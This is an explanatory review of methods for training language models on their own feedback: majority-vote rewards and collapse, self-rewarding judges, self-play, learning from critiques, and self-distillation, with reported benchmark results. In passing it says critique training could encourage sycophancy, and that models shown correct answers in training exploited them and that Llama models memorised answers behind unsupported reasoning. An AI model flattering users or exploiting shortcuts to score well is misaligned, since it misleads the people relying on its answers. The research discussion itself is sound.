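Here N is the number of problems and λ is how strongly the shared weights affect each one. F_start is the initial push on each problem, and F_max is the largest possible push, about 0.096. If the model initially gives its most common answer to each problem 62% of the time, F_start is about 0.058 and the logarithm is about 0.51. Collapse then begins at about 500 problems if λ is 0.1, and at about 125 if λ is 0.2. In these simulations, a model that initially gives its most common answers more than 79% of the time never collapses, however many problems there are.

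These values of λ are only illustrations, and Ding tested the theory on a small Transformer, not a large language model. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back, which is good evidence for the mechanism. But the theory's predictions of which runs would collapse, based on the network before training, were right no more often than predicting collapse every time.

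Rewarding variety across the whole batch of answers stopped the network from giving the same answer to everything, but it then collapsed in a different way, and accuracy still suffered. *Co-rewarding* (2025) addresses this by checking whether answers agree when the question is reworded. As with translation, a mistake caused by one wording may not recur in another. On three Qwen models, this method stayed stable while plain majority voting declined sharply.

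### Judging its own answers

Most requests, such as a request for a poem, have no single final answer to vote on. A self-rewarding model therefore judges its own answers, and its judgements serve as the reward. Zweiger and colleagues explain that such methods rely on judging being easier than writing, and are limited by how well the model can judge.

Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Instructions are all you need*, trained a separate judge from the model's own answers. Their aim was to improve how well models follow several constraints at once:

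1. GPT-4o adds up to five constraints to each of 3,000 instructions.
2. The model answers each instruction with one constraint, then with two, and so on.
3. The answer written after a constraint was added becomes an example of following it, and the answer from just before becomes an example of not following it.
4. A judge trains on these examples to estimate the probability that an answer follows a constraint.
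5. The model trains with GRPO, and its reward is the average score over all the constraints.

For example, the model might write an email about a late delivery, then rewrite it in the style of a pirate. The judge can learn the pirate style from this pair without anyone labelling either email. The method would work less well for a constraint such as "be polite", because the first email was probably polite too.

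After training, eight models improved on most tests, including tests with constraints unlike those in training. The average gain was about 2.8 points on AgentIF, which tests instructions for agents, and about 3.6 points on MultiChallenge, which tests long conversations. One 8-billion-parameter model had some of the largest gains on these tests, 6.1 and 7.3 points respectively, but got slightly worse on a writing test.

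Much of the training signal came from outside the model, although the paper calls the method label-free. GPT-4o wrote the constraints, and programs checked 23 kinds of them, such as whether an answer is valid JSON. The training data also contained 4,501 mathematics problems and 1,929 science questions, with rewards for correct answers. When the researchers removed the programs' checks and relied on the judge alone, a 7-billion-weight model gained 5.8 points on IFEval instead of 10.0. On Collie, another test of constraints, it scored 20.1, down from 25.2 before this training.

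In the same study, a simpler self-rewarding method raised that model's IFEval score from 61.7% to 65.1%, while the full method raised it to 71.7%. A second model scored 73.9% before training, 75.2% with self-rewarding and 78.9% with the full method. However, the full method also used the programs' checks, so the comparison does not show that a trained judge is better than self-rewarding by itself.

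Training a model to follow instructions better can weaken its reasoning. *Beyond the Trade-off* (2025), a closely related paper by the same researchers, reports that the 7-billion-weight model fell from 51.2% to 49.9% on AIME 2024 and from 38.7% to 36.0% on AIME 2025. Its average on six tests of reasoning and knowledge stayed at 52.0%, so the losses were small and limited to some tests. Instruction following fell further when another Qwen model was trained to reason. That model's AIME 2024 score rose from 7.2% to 8.9%, but its score on FollowBench, a test of constraints, fell from 55.1% to 49.4%. The self-supervised training then recovered a little over half of that loss.

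### Setting its own problems

In self-play, a model supplies the problems as well as the answers. In several systems described by He and colleagues, one model sets problems and another solves them, and the solver is rewarded when its answer matches the majority vote. One of these systems, R-Zero, gives the setter the highest reward when the solver is about 50% confident, which keeps the problems from being too easy or too hard.

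It also favours problems on which the vote is unreliable. If all eight attempts at a problem agree, the answer is probably right, but the model has little left to learn from the problem. If only four agree, there is more to learn, but the most common answer is more likely to be wrong, which makes the reward less reliable unless there is an outside check.

A program can provide this check when an answer is easier to verify than to find. In the number game Countdown, finding an expression that equals 40 may take many attempts, but a calculator can check each one immediately. The model can make up any number of puzzles without anyone writing an answer key. The outside information is the rules of arithmetic, which the calculator applies correctly even when the model is confident in a wrong answer.

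He and colleagues trained models with rewards based on this difference between finding and checking an answer. Performance kept improving without the collapse they had seen with voting, though they call this evidence preliminary. The approach also suits only a narrow range of tasks, since no program can check a medical diagnosis or a poem the way a calculator checks a sum.

### Learning from critiques

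A reward of 0 tells a model that its answer was wrong, while a critique can tell it where it went wrong. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, trained models to make better use of critiques. The critic could be the same model as the learner, because it had the correct solution in its prompt:

1. The learner attempts a problem, and a program checks the answer.
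2. If the answer is right, the learner earns a reward of 1 and the conversation ends.
3. If it is wrong, the critic explains the mistake without revealing the answer, and the learner tries again.
4. If the learner is still wrong when it runs out of turns, the reward is 0.

The researchers used this method to train Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics alone and compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning that allowed one attempt. They then tested the models in other areas. The first three tests in the table included a critic, while the others were games and tasks with several turns but no critic.

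| Test | Original model | Ordinary RL | RL with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC puzzles | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Programming contests | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguistic puzzles | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |
| Mazes | 75.0 | 78.4 | 87.5 |
| Sorting words into groups | 53.0 | 44.8 | 72.0 |
| Decoding circuits | 17.9 | 31.9 | 26.4 |
| Editing code | 21.3 | 12.2 | 18.7 |

Extra turns with a critic can help even a model that ignores the critiques, because it gets more chances to be right. All three versions had this same advantage, so the comparison with ordinary RL is a fair test of whether the model learned to use critiques. The original model often repeated its first answer after the critic had pointed out the mistake. The trained model was more likely to change its answer.

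On ten tasks without a critic, the average score rose by about 5 points, but mazes, word groups and circuits accounted for more than four-fifths of the gain. Ordinary RL raised or lowered some scores by 8 to 14 points, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Still, training on mathematics gave the model no practice with mazes, so it probably learned something general about acting on what happened in earlier turns.

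The learner still depended on an answer key for both the critiques and the rewards. To remove the need for it at test time, Klissarov and colleagues also trained the model to predict the critic's remarks without seeing the solution. The model could then criticise and correct its own attempts, and it did even better this way than with help from a critic that had the correct solution. But it had learned to criticise from remarks informed by correct solutions, so the result shows that a model can absorb outside feedback but leaves open whether it can do without any.

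A model that changes its answer more readily may also do so when the criticism is wrong. The researchers say this training could encourage sycophancy. The critic in their experiments knew the answer, so the results offer little evidence about how models respond to mistaken users.

Showing a model the right answer works much less well. In *LANPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) put the correct answers to training problems into the prompt during RL. Accuracy on those problems rose quickly, but test accuracy was no better than with ordinary GRPO, because the model had learned to use the answer it was shown. In another experiment, they showed the model correct solutions to other problems, and it often ignored them.

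Their alternative was to have the model review its earlier attempts without being told whether they were right. Training still used a checked reward for the revised answers. A 14-billion-weight model trained this way averaged 64.0% on four mathematics tests, compared with 62.3% for GRPO, and reached 67.8% when it also reviewed its answers during the test. Its first answers improved only slightly, so most of the gain over GRPO came from reviewing answers during the test, which takes extra computing.

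### Learning from hindsight

Self-distillation replaces the written critique with a second set of predictions. One copy of the model acts without access to the outcome, and another copy receives the outcome and reassesses the action. The first copy is then trained to match the second copy's predictions.

Suppose a shop's AI assistant calls a tool to cancel an order but leaves out the order number, and the tool returns an error. When the assistant wrote the call, it assigned a 30% probability to including the number. A copy of the assistant that has read the error assigns 90%. Training moves the assistant towards 90%, so it becomes more likely to include the number without seeing the error first.

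Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, found that this helped only modestly on its own. They therefore added a second objective and trained the model to reduce

loss = a × (difference between the two copies) + b × (error in predicting the outcome)

where a and b set the weight of each part. To reduce the second part, the assistant has to learn that leaving out the number causes an error. This also makes the second copy a better teacher, since it comes from the same model and now has a better grasp of what the tools do.

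The researchers tested the method on customer service tasks and on tasks that involve writing code to operate apps. With Qwen3-8B, it beat GRPO by 4.1 points on customer service and 3.6 points on the app tasks, even though only GRPO received rewards for completing the tasks. An earlier form of self-distillation, which used feedback but did not learn to predict it, scored 2.3 and 7.1 points below GRPO. Learning to predict the feedback therefore seems to explain the improvement.

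This method uses a great deal of outside information but no answer key. Every error message contains something true about the tools that the model may not have known. Guo and colleagues describe other forms of self-distillation that give the second copy a reference solution or a demonstration instead.

### When a model's own feedback has helped

The voting experiments suggest that a model can learn from agreement among its own answers if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, and if training stops early or uses few problems. He and colleagues found that training on small sets of problems avoided collapse even when the model's initial majority answers were all wrong. They therefore recommend self-generated rewards mainly for adapting a model to a small set of test problems, not for training it on ever larger sets.

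The starting model also matters. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on very few problems, with partly wrong answers, or with rewards the models generated themselves. Under all three conditions, Qwen models improved on new problems in mathematics and science. Llama models generally did not, and neither did Qwen models trained on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data.

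Fast learning was a sign of poor generalisation. Trained on eight mathematics problems with accurate rewards, a small Qwen model built for mathematics took 302 steps to reach its highest training reward, and by then had gained 29.7 points on MATH500. A Llama model took 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. The Llama models often gave the right answer after reasoning that didn't support it, which suggests that they were memorising the answers. Their answers were also more varied than Qwen's, so variety alone does not make a model learn well from weak feedback.

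The comparison is not entirely fair, because the Llama models had already been through post-training, while the Qwen models were base models, whose gains may come partly from answer format. But Rahman and colleagues also tested a Llama base model and found that it needed more outside training before it could learn from its own feedback. After fine-tuning on worked reasoning, it could learn under all three conditions, and further pretraining on mathematics increased the benefit. Fine-tuning on only the final solutions to the same problems did not work.
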